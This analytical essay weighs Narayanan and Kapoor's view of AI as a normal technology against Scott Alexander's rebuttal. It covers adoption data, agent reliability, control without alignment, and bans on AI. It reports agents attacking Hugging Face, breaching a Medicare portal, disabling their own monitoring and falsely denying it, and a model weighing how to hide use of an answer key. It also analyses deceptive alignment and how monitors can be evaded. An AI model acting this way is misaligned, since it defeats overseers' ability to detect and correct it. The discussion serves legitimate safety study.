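Financial markets provide an example of such an intervention. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. When the response comes only after the harm, as it did here, slow adoption helps if the first failures are small enough to survive and visible enough for someone to act on.

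Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that this reasoning depends on how quickly AI is adopted. In their 2025 essay, they write that safety regulation would be harder if AI spread too quickly for regulators to act in time. They had not yet seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. Most of the predictive systems they had catalogued, such as criminal risk scores, still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

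### The dispute over doctors and "thinking" models

The essay cites a study finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it only occasionally, so it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 per cent of adults had adopted within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology.

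Alexander thinks AI Snake Oil's argument focuses on the wrong users. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how quickly AI spreads. He writes that a hospital has to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff before it can introduce a tool for predicting disease, while a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches his own experience as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

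In the guide, the authors reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what purpose. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, which it calls "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

They also look at how doctors use AI. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used it, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Even that use is fairly safe, they argue, because an unreliable assistant can still help a doctor catch mistakes. Doctors who let AI make their decisions would risk malpractice claims and breach their professional codes.

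The figures of 76 and 12 per cent measure different things, though they are still hard to reconcile. A doctor who asks ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has overlooked anything is using it for a clinical decision, but not necessarily for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of an AI's answer, which would be the best measure of AI's influence.

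The figure for thinking models supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case less than it first seems to. They report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically whether to use a thinking model. This shows that product design matters, as their framework predicts, but also that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption for hundreds of millions of people at once. Obstacles such as malpractice law will take longer to change.

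Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer to the claim that the boldest users set the pace is the example of self-driving cars, where the boldest companies lost. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence after safety problems and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously poor safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

They acknowledge that social media went differently. Unlike a car's role in a crash, the harm a recommendation algorithm does to someone is very hard to prove, so neither customers nor regulators punished the platforms quickly. Alexander's own example, the chatbot Grok, is closer to social media. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse on the social network X. Grok's owner took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

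### Adoption figures for 2026

The polling company Gallup has found that AI use at work has risen steadily since then. The figures for August 2026 come from Gallup's summary of its research, and the earlier ones come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
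| Every day | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

Businesses appear to be further behind. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because a small shop and a large bank each count as one business. But the difference fits Alexander's observation that workers often start using AI without waiting for their employers.

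Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey. In May 2026, 45.2 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, and it accounted for 6.3 per cent of all working hours. If users and non-users work equally long hours, the average user's share is:

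share of a user's hours = 6.3% / 45.2% ≈ 14%

That is about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. The tracker also estimates that AI saves 2.2 per cent of all working hours, or about two hours a week for each user.

Both sides can find support in these numbers. In less than two years, the share of working hours that involve generative AI has risen to at least 1.8 times the highest estimate for August 2024. Generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet more than 90 per cent of working time still involves no generative AI, and two thirds of employees use AI less than a few times a week.

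There is also little sign so far of workplaces reorganising around AI in the way that made electric factories more productive. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* finds that AI's benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how they collaborate. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, adoption is well under way but diffusion has barely begun, and their description of the economy has held up well.

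### Why unreliable agents spread slowly

Adoption is slow partly because businesses cannot yet trust AI agents to work alone. In one well-known case, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and four colleagues released a paper that tries to measure agents' reliability separately from how often they succeed.

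The version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* published later that year (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turns them into 12 measures.

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
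- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its score for that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The researchers average this over all tasks. Two agents can both be right 60 per cent of the time and get very different scores. An agent that always succeeds at the same six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four scores 1, while an agent that succeeds at each task in three out of five attempts scores only 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and keep people on the rest, but it could not safely give the second agent any of the ten.

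Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released in the 24 months up to the middle of 2026. They gave agents 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, and had them repeat each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to changes in wording. Recent models were better at judging their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained common. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

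How much an agent's errors limit its adoption depends on whether a person reviews its work. Coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers can review their suggestions and discard the bad ones. If an agent issues refunds without review, nobody catches its errors. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and is right 99 per cent of the time makes an average of 100 mistakes a day. At 99.999 per cent, it makes an average of one every ten days.

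Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, their newsletter post on the paper, that high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level. They admit that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the last. If going from 90 to 99 per cent took two years, going from 99 to 99.999 per cent would take another six.

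The finding is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample. The researchers ran each set of tasks with only one kind of supporting software and did not test popular agents such as Claude Code. They expect every tenfold improvement to be equally hard, but that is a guess, as they more or less say.

Unreliability is also a much smaller obstacle for some users than for others. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent:

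chance that all five attempts succeed = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

An airline needs something close to the first result, because every customer matters. A researcher looking for a better training method, or a hacker looking for a way into a network, may need only the second. If failures matter little and success is easy to recognise, they can use an agent long before an airline can. But an AI system secretly trying to gain power would have to avoid detection at every step, so inconsistency would be a serious handicap.

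### Adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces

Alexander's strongest objection would stand even if every hospital and airline adopted AI slowly. In the AI 2027 scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The economy's productivity depends on how much the average firm uses AI, but a catastrophe could happen as soon as anyone uses it in a way that could cause one.

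The objection is most convincing when applied to AI companies. They already use their newest models for research before selling them, so the four stages happen almost at once. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If Narayanan and Kapoor counted tests and internal research as deployment, their claim that harm comes from deployment would still be true. But deployment would then sometimes follow invention within days, leaving outsiders almost no time to respond.

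The evidence about governments is weaker. Alexander cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also mentions reports that American officials may have used a chatbot to set tariffs in April 2025, which the government denied. If those reports were true, a single conversation could have large consequences, so hours of use are a poor measure of AI's influence on government. But the authors' point about doctors also applies to officials, since an official who asks AI for help with a memo has not given it any authority.

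On military adoption, Alexander points to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. The contracts show that the military intends to use AI, but not how much it relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer little reassurance here because they leave military AI out of their analysis. They argue that countries have little reason to race to deploy unsafe civilian AI, since most of the accidents would happen at home. They compare this with nuclear power, which never led to an arms race, though they note that nuclear weapons did.

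The authors do not appear to have answered this objection directly. Their guide does not discuss the three groups, though they promise a longer essay on the speed of diffusion. They do write in the guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that the safety argument rests mainly on people's ability to control AI without first aligning it. They went further in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". In their view, the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

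This position is sensible, but it makes the guide's remark about not fretting over the speed of capability development much less reassuring. If attackers and AI companies can use a new capability immediately, the speed of development matters a great deal, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts it.

Slow adoption still limits some dangers. A system that escaped human control would have few robots and automated factories to take over. Alexander agrees that these will spread more slowly than chatbots, though he expects AI to help overcome the obstacles. Slow adoption also gives regulators time to prevent ordinary accidents in medicine and transport. In cybersecurity, however, it can increase the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems with weak defences, and want them to use AI to find their own vulnerabilities.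 If these organisations take years to adopt such tools and attackers take weeks, the delay helps the attackers.

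## Misalignment and control without alignment

An organisation that adopts AI slowly can test a system in unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such tests in their answer to the paperclip scenario, in which an AI takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the resources people need to survive.

In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a system with so little common sense would fail in minor roles like this one long before anyone gave it a powerful one, because organisations normally require a new technology to succeed in less important work first.

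### Literal orders and learned goals

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reinforcement learning is notorious for such failures. A system rewarded for raising a single score over a long period may find a way to do so that its developers never intended. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

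Alexander doubts that companies test as carefully as this argument requires. In an appendix to his reply for the AI Futures Project, he links Grok's "MechaHitler" episode to an instruction to avoid political correctness. Nobody seems to have checked beforehand how literally Grok would take that instruction. Grok's owner took it down, as the robot's makers would, but Grok already had an enormous audience and was not being tested in a minor role.

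Language models have made it less plausible that a machine would take its instructions too literally. A chatbot can tell that someone who wants paperclips quickly does not want them stolen. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that these models learn from human writing and behave in fairly human ways. This weakens the old assumption that a system's intelligence has nothing to do with its morals.

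Alexander thinks this was a temporary reprieve. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that companies wanted agents that finish tasks, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and games. He expects this training to give systems goals of their own, such as succeeding at the current task and repeating whatever earned rewards before. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 while answering about 5 per cent of unrelated questions, apparently because its training had rewarded calculator use. The habit was harmless, but a test of common sense would not have predicted it, because it did not come from misunderstanding an instruction.

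### A system that behaves well until it has power

Early tests are less useful against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to act against people, a behavior researchers call deceptive alignment.

A good record is weaker evidence against deception than against clumsiness. In an invented example, a company thinks a new system is probably sound, but it allows a 10 per cent chance that the system is over-literal and fails one minor job in ten, and another 10 per cent chance that it is deceptive and behaves perfectly until it has power. The system then completes 50 minor jobs without a failure. An over-literal system would do this only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰), while a sound or deceptive one would always do it.

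| Kind of system | Probability before the jobs | Probability after 50 jobs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 88.8% |
| Over-literal | 10% | 0.06% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 11.1% |

The record almost rules out the over-literal system, but it makes deception slightly more likely. A deceptive system that slipped up in one job out of a hundred would be much easier to catch. After 500 jobs without a failure, the probability that the system was of this kind would fall below 0.1 per cent. So testing in minor roles can catch deception too, provided the system makes mistakes and the tests resemble the situations in which it would misbehave. A system that would misbehave only when it could take over a bank's payments gives no sign of this while it is sorting letters.

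Kapoor and Narayanan call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one" and note that developers already test powerful models for it. They accept that the value of examining a system's internals depends on its design and on how much companies spend on learning to interpret it.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 supports both sides on this point. Alexander reports that Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was trying out a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and the tool showed Mythos considering how to hide what it had done. The model evidently had some idea that it was breaking the rules. The developers could see this, as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope, but Alexander says it was lucky that the tool was running.

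A simpler way to detect deception is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and this has become less reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra can reveal about possible misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on two things:

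flags = cases of misbehaviour × share of cases that the monitor notices

Astra would get half as many flags if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved as often as before and the monitor caught half as much of it. Astra did better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But deception may be getting harder to detect while becoming rarer, and treating it as an engineering problem, as the essay does, assumes that detection will keep up.

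### Control without alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan's larger claim is that people can stay in control of AI systems even without aligning the systems' goals, so their case does not depend entirely on detecting deception. In the September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that this control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea and insists that technical progress on alignment is urgent.

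The essay describes two extreme ways to keep an AI system safe and finds little use for either. At one extreme, people trust the system's training and let it make all safety decisions while it runs. To decide well, the system would need to know a lot about its users, perhaps including their personal data. Giving one program that much access is bad security, because anyone who hijacked it would also get the data. At the other extreme, a person approves every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation and, as the chess and reviewing examples suggest, people often end up approving actions without really checking them.

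Engineers already use many methods between the extremes for other machines and software. The table applies some of the essay's examples to an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Method | What it could mean for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Staff test the agent before it starts work and again every few months |
| Monitoring | Software watches payments as they happen and alerts a person to unusual ones |
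| Least privilege | The agent can pay approved suppliers, but cannot add new ones or open personnel files |
| Circuit breaker | All payments stop when the day's total passes a set limit |
| Fail-safe | If the agent malfunctions, payments wait for a person |
| Reversibility | The company can recall any payment for 24 hours |
| Oversight by another AI | A simpler, more reliable system checks each proposed payment |

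None of these methods requires the company to know what goals the agent has. Together they also protect better than any one of them does alone. Suppose that monitoring, the payment limit and a weekly audit each miss one bad payment in ten. If they fail independently, the share of bad payments that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

Many more bad payments get through if the checks can fail together. If the agent finds a way around all three in just 2 per cent of cases, about 2.1 per cent of bad payments get through, 21 times as many as when the checks fail independently. An ordinary malfunction rarely defeats several safeguards at once, but a capable system trying to avoid them might. The claim that control is fairly easy therefore depends on the authors' earlier argument that AI alone will not be much more capable than people with AI. They add that control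 would be even easier if AI did not become superhuman at persuasion.

They also mention two ways their optimism could fail. A company might be so large that one failure did immense damage before the market could punish it, for example if its agent ran on almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. Or an obscure user's agent might escape and copy itself. They would address the first risk by preventing so much power from concentrating. They treat the second as a form of misalignment and expect defences outside the system, such as well-secured infrastructure, to contain it.

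### Computer security and espionage

Alexander thinks that methods like these belong to ordinary computer security and would fail against a superintelligent opponent. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will stop everyone else, but Mossad will get your data if it wants it, whatever you do.

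Alexander argues that ordinary security works because defenders can rely on three things. They know for certain that some of their tools, such as spam filters, are not plotting against them. Their attackers have fewer resources than a state. And attackers who get away with a crime still live under a legal order that they cannot overthrow. Intelligence agencies can't rely on these assumptions. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, so it makes their loyalty a central concern. Alexander sees alignment as the equivalent for AI. He compares AI Snake Oil's approach to using a secure web connection against Mossad, and his own to making sure that Mossad never wants to kill you.

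The comparison shows what changes when the threat comes from inside. The bank that guards its payments with an AI system needs to know whether that system is loyal, and filtering strangers' emails won't tell it. But real intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone. They know that vetting fails, so they also follow the principle of least privilege, giving each employee only the secrets the job requires. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests during the nine years he spied for Moscow. His case supports using both kinds of protection, but it also suggests that even together they may take years to catch a traitor.

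AI developers can copy a model and test it in thousands of invented situations, which the CIA can hardly do with a recruit. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results for Astra.

Alexander also concedes that control is important in the early stages, while AI is close to human ability and people can still contain it, because it buys time to find something better. In the better ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. He thinks control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent than it was in 2025. So he and the authors agree about what companies should do with today's agents, but disagree about how long control will be enough.

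### Research on a system that does not exist yet

Buying time helps only if people can use it to prepare. *AI Snake Oil* argues that research on a hypothetical superintelligence is inherently limited because nobody has built one, so researchers have to guess how it would work and what might go wrong. The essay takes a similar view of the world after the period it describes, and says people will be better able to prepare for that world once they reach that period.

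Alexander replies that by then it may be too late. He guesses from the essay's comparison with the Industrial Revolution that Narayanan and Kapoor mean a gap of perhaps 50 to 100 years, though they have never given him a figure. He thinks some early preparation would be worthwhile even over such a period. People today wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, and had prescribed fewer antibiotics.

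These examples support preparing early when people already know what to do. Governments knew how to build reactors and houses decades ago. But nobody knows the remedy for a future superintelligence, and work on the wrong design could be wasted. AI Snake Oil's objection is strongest here, and it would have applied to much alignment research in 2014, when Bostrom published his book and no system resembled the ones he described.

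It applies less to current research, because models that conceal what they are doing already exist, and researchers can study why training produces them and whether a remedy for one model works on the next. The authors also want more of this research, but for a different purpose. They credit AI safety researchers with many useful ideas for controlling ordinary systems and complain that people judge the field by the unrealistic goal of guaranteeing that a superintelligence will share human values.

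The remaining dispute is about how long a system would show signs of a problem before it became uncontrollable. If researchers have twenty years, they can study the actual system instead of guessing. If AI research speeds up, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might, they could have only a few months, so work on a remedy that takes five years to develop would need to be well under way already.

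### OpenAI's agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October report "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". This count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

The best-known incident is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "a significant security incident", as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

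Alexander sees the paperclip pattern in the Hugging Face attack. The models had an ordinary goal, to do well in a test, and pursued it in a way nobody intended. Some people replied that the models were only doing what OpenAI had told them to, but Alexander points out that the same is true of the paperclip machine. In mitigation, he notes that it was a hacking test, that OpenAI had removed some of the models' usual safeguards for it, and that experts suspected the company had set up the environment badly. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these models did, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control.

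Others read the attack as an engineering failure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, traces the whole escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure that had broader access than it needed, and recommends least privilege by default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for accidents that become almost inevitable when a system's many parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. Perrow concluded that people should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, because no safety measures could make such accidents rare enough.

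The two readings are compatible. The models did something their makers did not want, which is misalignment as the essay defines it, and tighter permissions would probably have stopped them. The case supports the essay's claim that control can work without alignment. It is much worse for its claim that control is not particularly hard, since one of the richest AI companies in the world failed to apply a basic rule of computer security while running a test it knew to be dangerous.

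In the weeks around the disclosure, two bipartisan pairs of members of Congress also proposed bills on AI control. One would require AI developers to report critical incidents and undergo audits. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly. Alexander thinks it may be too soon to credit the attack for the bills.

### Failures that outsiders heard about late

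The argument that systems will fail early in minor roles depends on people finding out about the failures. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

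OpenAI was also slow to disclose that its agents had written to several internet sites, including an old wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents* describes a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks but kept quiet while it dealt with the criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, and promised a framework.

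The law does not yet ensure that these events are reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. The European Union's AI Act requires some reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported. Narayanan and Kapoor have called for mandatory incident reporting since 2025. Their safety case depends on it more than Alexander's does, because they expect society to learn from small failures, and regulators can't learn from failures they hear about three months late or not at all.

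### Agents that weakened their own monitors

Until the autumn, the record of monitoring looked encouraging. As of June, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 25 cases in which an agent had overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. In five of them, what the agent did could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

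In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases of the kind METR had not found. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one later falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the agents were doing internal coding work, and OpenAI did not rate the cases among its most severe.

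OpenAI discovered what the agents had done, so some of its protection still worked. An obvious remedy is to take away agents' permission to change the monitors. The authors take this approach, and it may well be enough for agents like these. In *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, Rao (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that even the safeguards built to contain AI are vulnerable to it. The cases weaken the assumption that safeguards fail independently of the system they guard. They also fit Alexander's comparison with espionage, because the agents worked inside the company with access it had given them. Nothing published so far shows that the agents weakened the monitoring to gain power.

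### Tests before release and the shelved model

Tests before release have sometimes missed problems that appeared only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar process, in which people find a fault in restricted use and correct it before they trust the system with more. But OpenAI improved the model's goals and behaviour as well as the controls around it.

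Tests led OpenAI to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

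This is good evidence for the essay's view that deception is an engineering problem. The developers tested for it, found it and did not release the model, even though the delay presumably cost them money. Alexander's side can answer that the tests found only the deception the model failed to hide. They can also point out that OpenAI had just described GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment, so progress on one model evidently does not guarantee progress on the next.

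The decision is harder to reconcile with the idea of control without alignment. OpenAI already had broad monitoring in place and could have released the model with narrower permissions. Instead, it treated poor alignment as sufficient reason not to release the model, consistent with its statement that alignment is "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour.

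## Defending against specific threats instead of restricting AI

Alignment and control do little against malicious users, because an AI system that does what a criminal asks is working as designed. At the end of chapter 5, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a global ban on powerful AI and propose instead to secure the laboratories, networks and institutions that an attacker would have to get through. For example, a lock on a laboratory freezer works just as well against a thief who planned the burglary with a chatbot, and a misaligned AI system would have to get past the same lock.

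### The case for and against a ban

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training models bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4 in an open letter. Other campaigners want lasting international limits. Keep the Future Human, an online essay, proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on how much a finished system can use at a time. It argues that governments could enforce these limits without intrusive surveillance, because the necessary chips come through a very narrow supply chain.

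Kapoor and Narayanan make their fullest case against limiting how many people and organisations can get powerful AI in their essays. They call such policies "nonproliferation", which includes licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They first argued against nonproliferation in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 post on AI as Normal Technology, and claimed in the subtitle that it benefits only incumbents. In the 2025 essay, they add that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, that criminals can ignore licensing rules, and that inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

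Suppose, for example, that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number every year. Training would take about 3,100 chips after five years and about 100 after ten. Inspectors could watch a few huge data centres at first, but they would eventually have to watch ordinary businesses. A ban could therefore work for some years and then become much more intrusive or fail. It might last longer if it also slowed the research that reduces the number of chips needed.

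Governments would also have to agree to a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any country that understood the threat would want to join, since superintelligence would kill its own people too. It points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them. But a ban on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, and international law did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Governments would also need a shared view of the danger, which experts lack, and Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of its probability are too unreliable to justify drastic policies.

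### Why a model can't recognise misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that developers cannot make a model safe against misuse, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts outside the request. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. An attacker or a salesperson might ask AI to collect facts from the social media profiles of a company's employees, choose a target and write a friendly email about a project deadline.

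The March 2024 AI Snake Oil newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* makes the argument in more detail. The malicious part of a phishing attack is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. The essay applies the same reasoning to propaganda. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading stories increased hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

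The authors would put the main defences where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings about dangerous sites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and training for staff. They also think companies can catch misuse more easily by examining an account's history than by judging one request at a time. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and that each of several independent warning signs is ten times as common among phishers as among other users:

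odds that the account belongs to a phisher = (1 / 9,999) × 10^(number of warning signs)

With one sign, the chance that the user is malicious is still only about 1 in 1,000, so blocking the account would almost certainly punish an innocent person. With four signs, the chance is about 50 per cent, which is high enough for a person to investigate. But this method works only when a company runs the model for its users, because nobody can monitor how people use an open-weight model they have downloaded. AI Snake Oil accepts that closed models have an advantage here.

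The essay's title is more absolute than its argument. The essay makes exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and calls a blanket refusal to generate nudity a worthwhile trade-off. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case. That is a better rule. Refusing all requests for help with emails would be absurd, because millions of people need that help. Very few need help making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and a mistake could do enormous harm, so a developer can reasonably refuse many harmless questions on that subject.

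AI agents have also weakened the argument about context since 2024. A single agent that finds the target, writes the email, sets up the fake web page and collects the passwords has access to the whole plan. A careful attacker can still split the work among several accounts or models, but that takes more skill and effort.

### Resilience and the fear of central control

Narayanan and Kapoor call their alternative resilience. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Marchant and Stevens compare four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before any harm, and liability and resilience, which deal with harm that has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough in advance for the first two to work. They think liability is better, but the cause of a harm is often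 uncertain, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. In their version of resilience, much of the work happens before an attack, so that less can go wrong and recovery is quicker.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting AI would make society less resilient. If a few companies supplied every model, a single flaw could affect nearly every product, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. If the only safeguard were that few people had powerful AI, one leaked model would remove it. Restrictions would also mean that only the staff of those few companies had the access needed for serious safety research.

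The argument about single points of failure is right for some dangers, but the opposite is true for others. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. In one case, everyone uses the same model. In the other, ten independent models each have a tenth of the users.

| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users exposed to a flaw | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that every user is exposed at once | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
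| Chance that at least one model is flawed | 10% | 65% |

Having ten models instead of one is far safer if the worst outcome is that every bank and hospital fails together, but more dangerous if a single flawed system could cause a catastrophe by itself. This is why the same policy can seem prudent to Narayanan and Kapoor and reckless to people who fear superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models and competition would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control.

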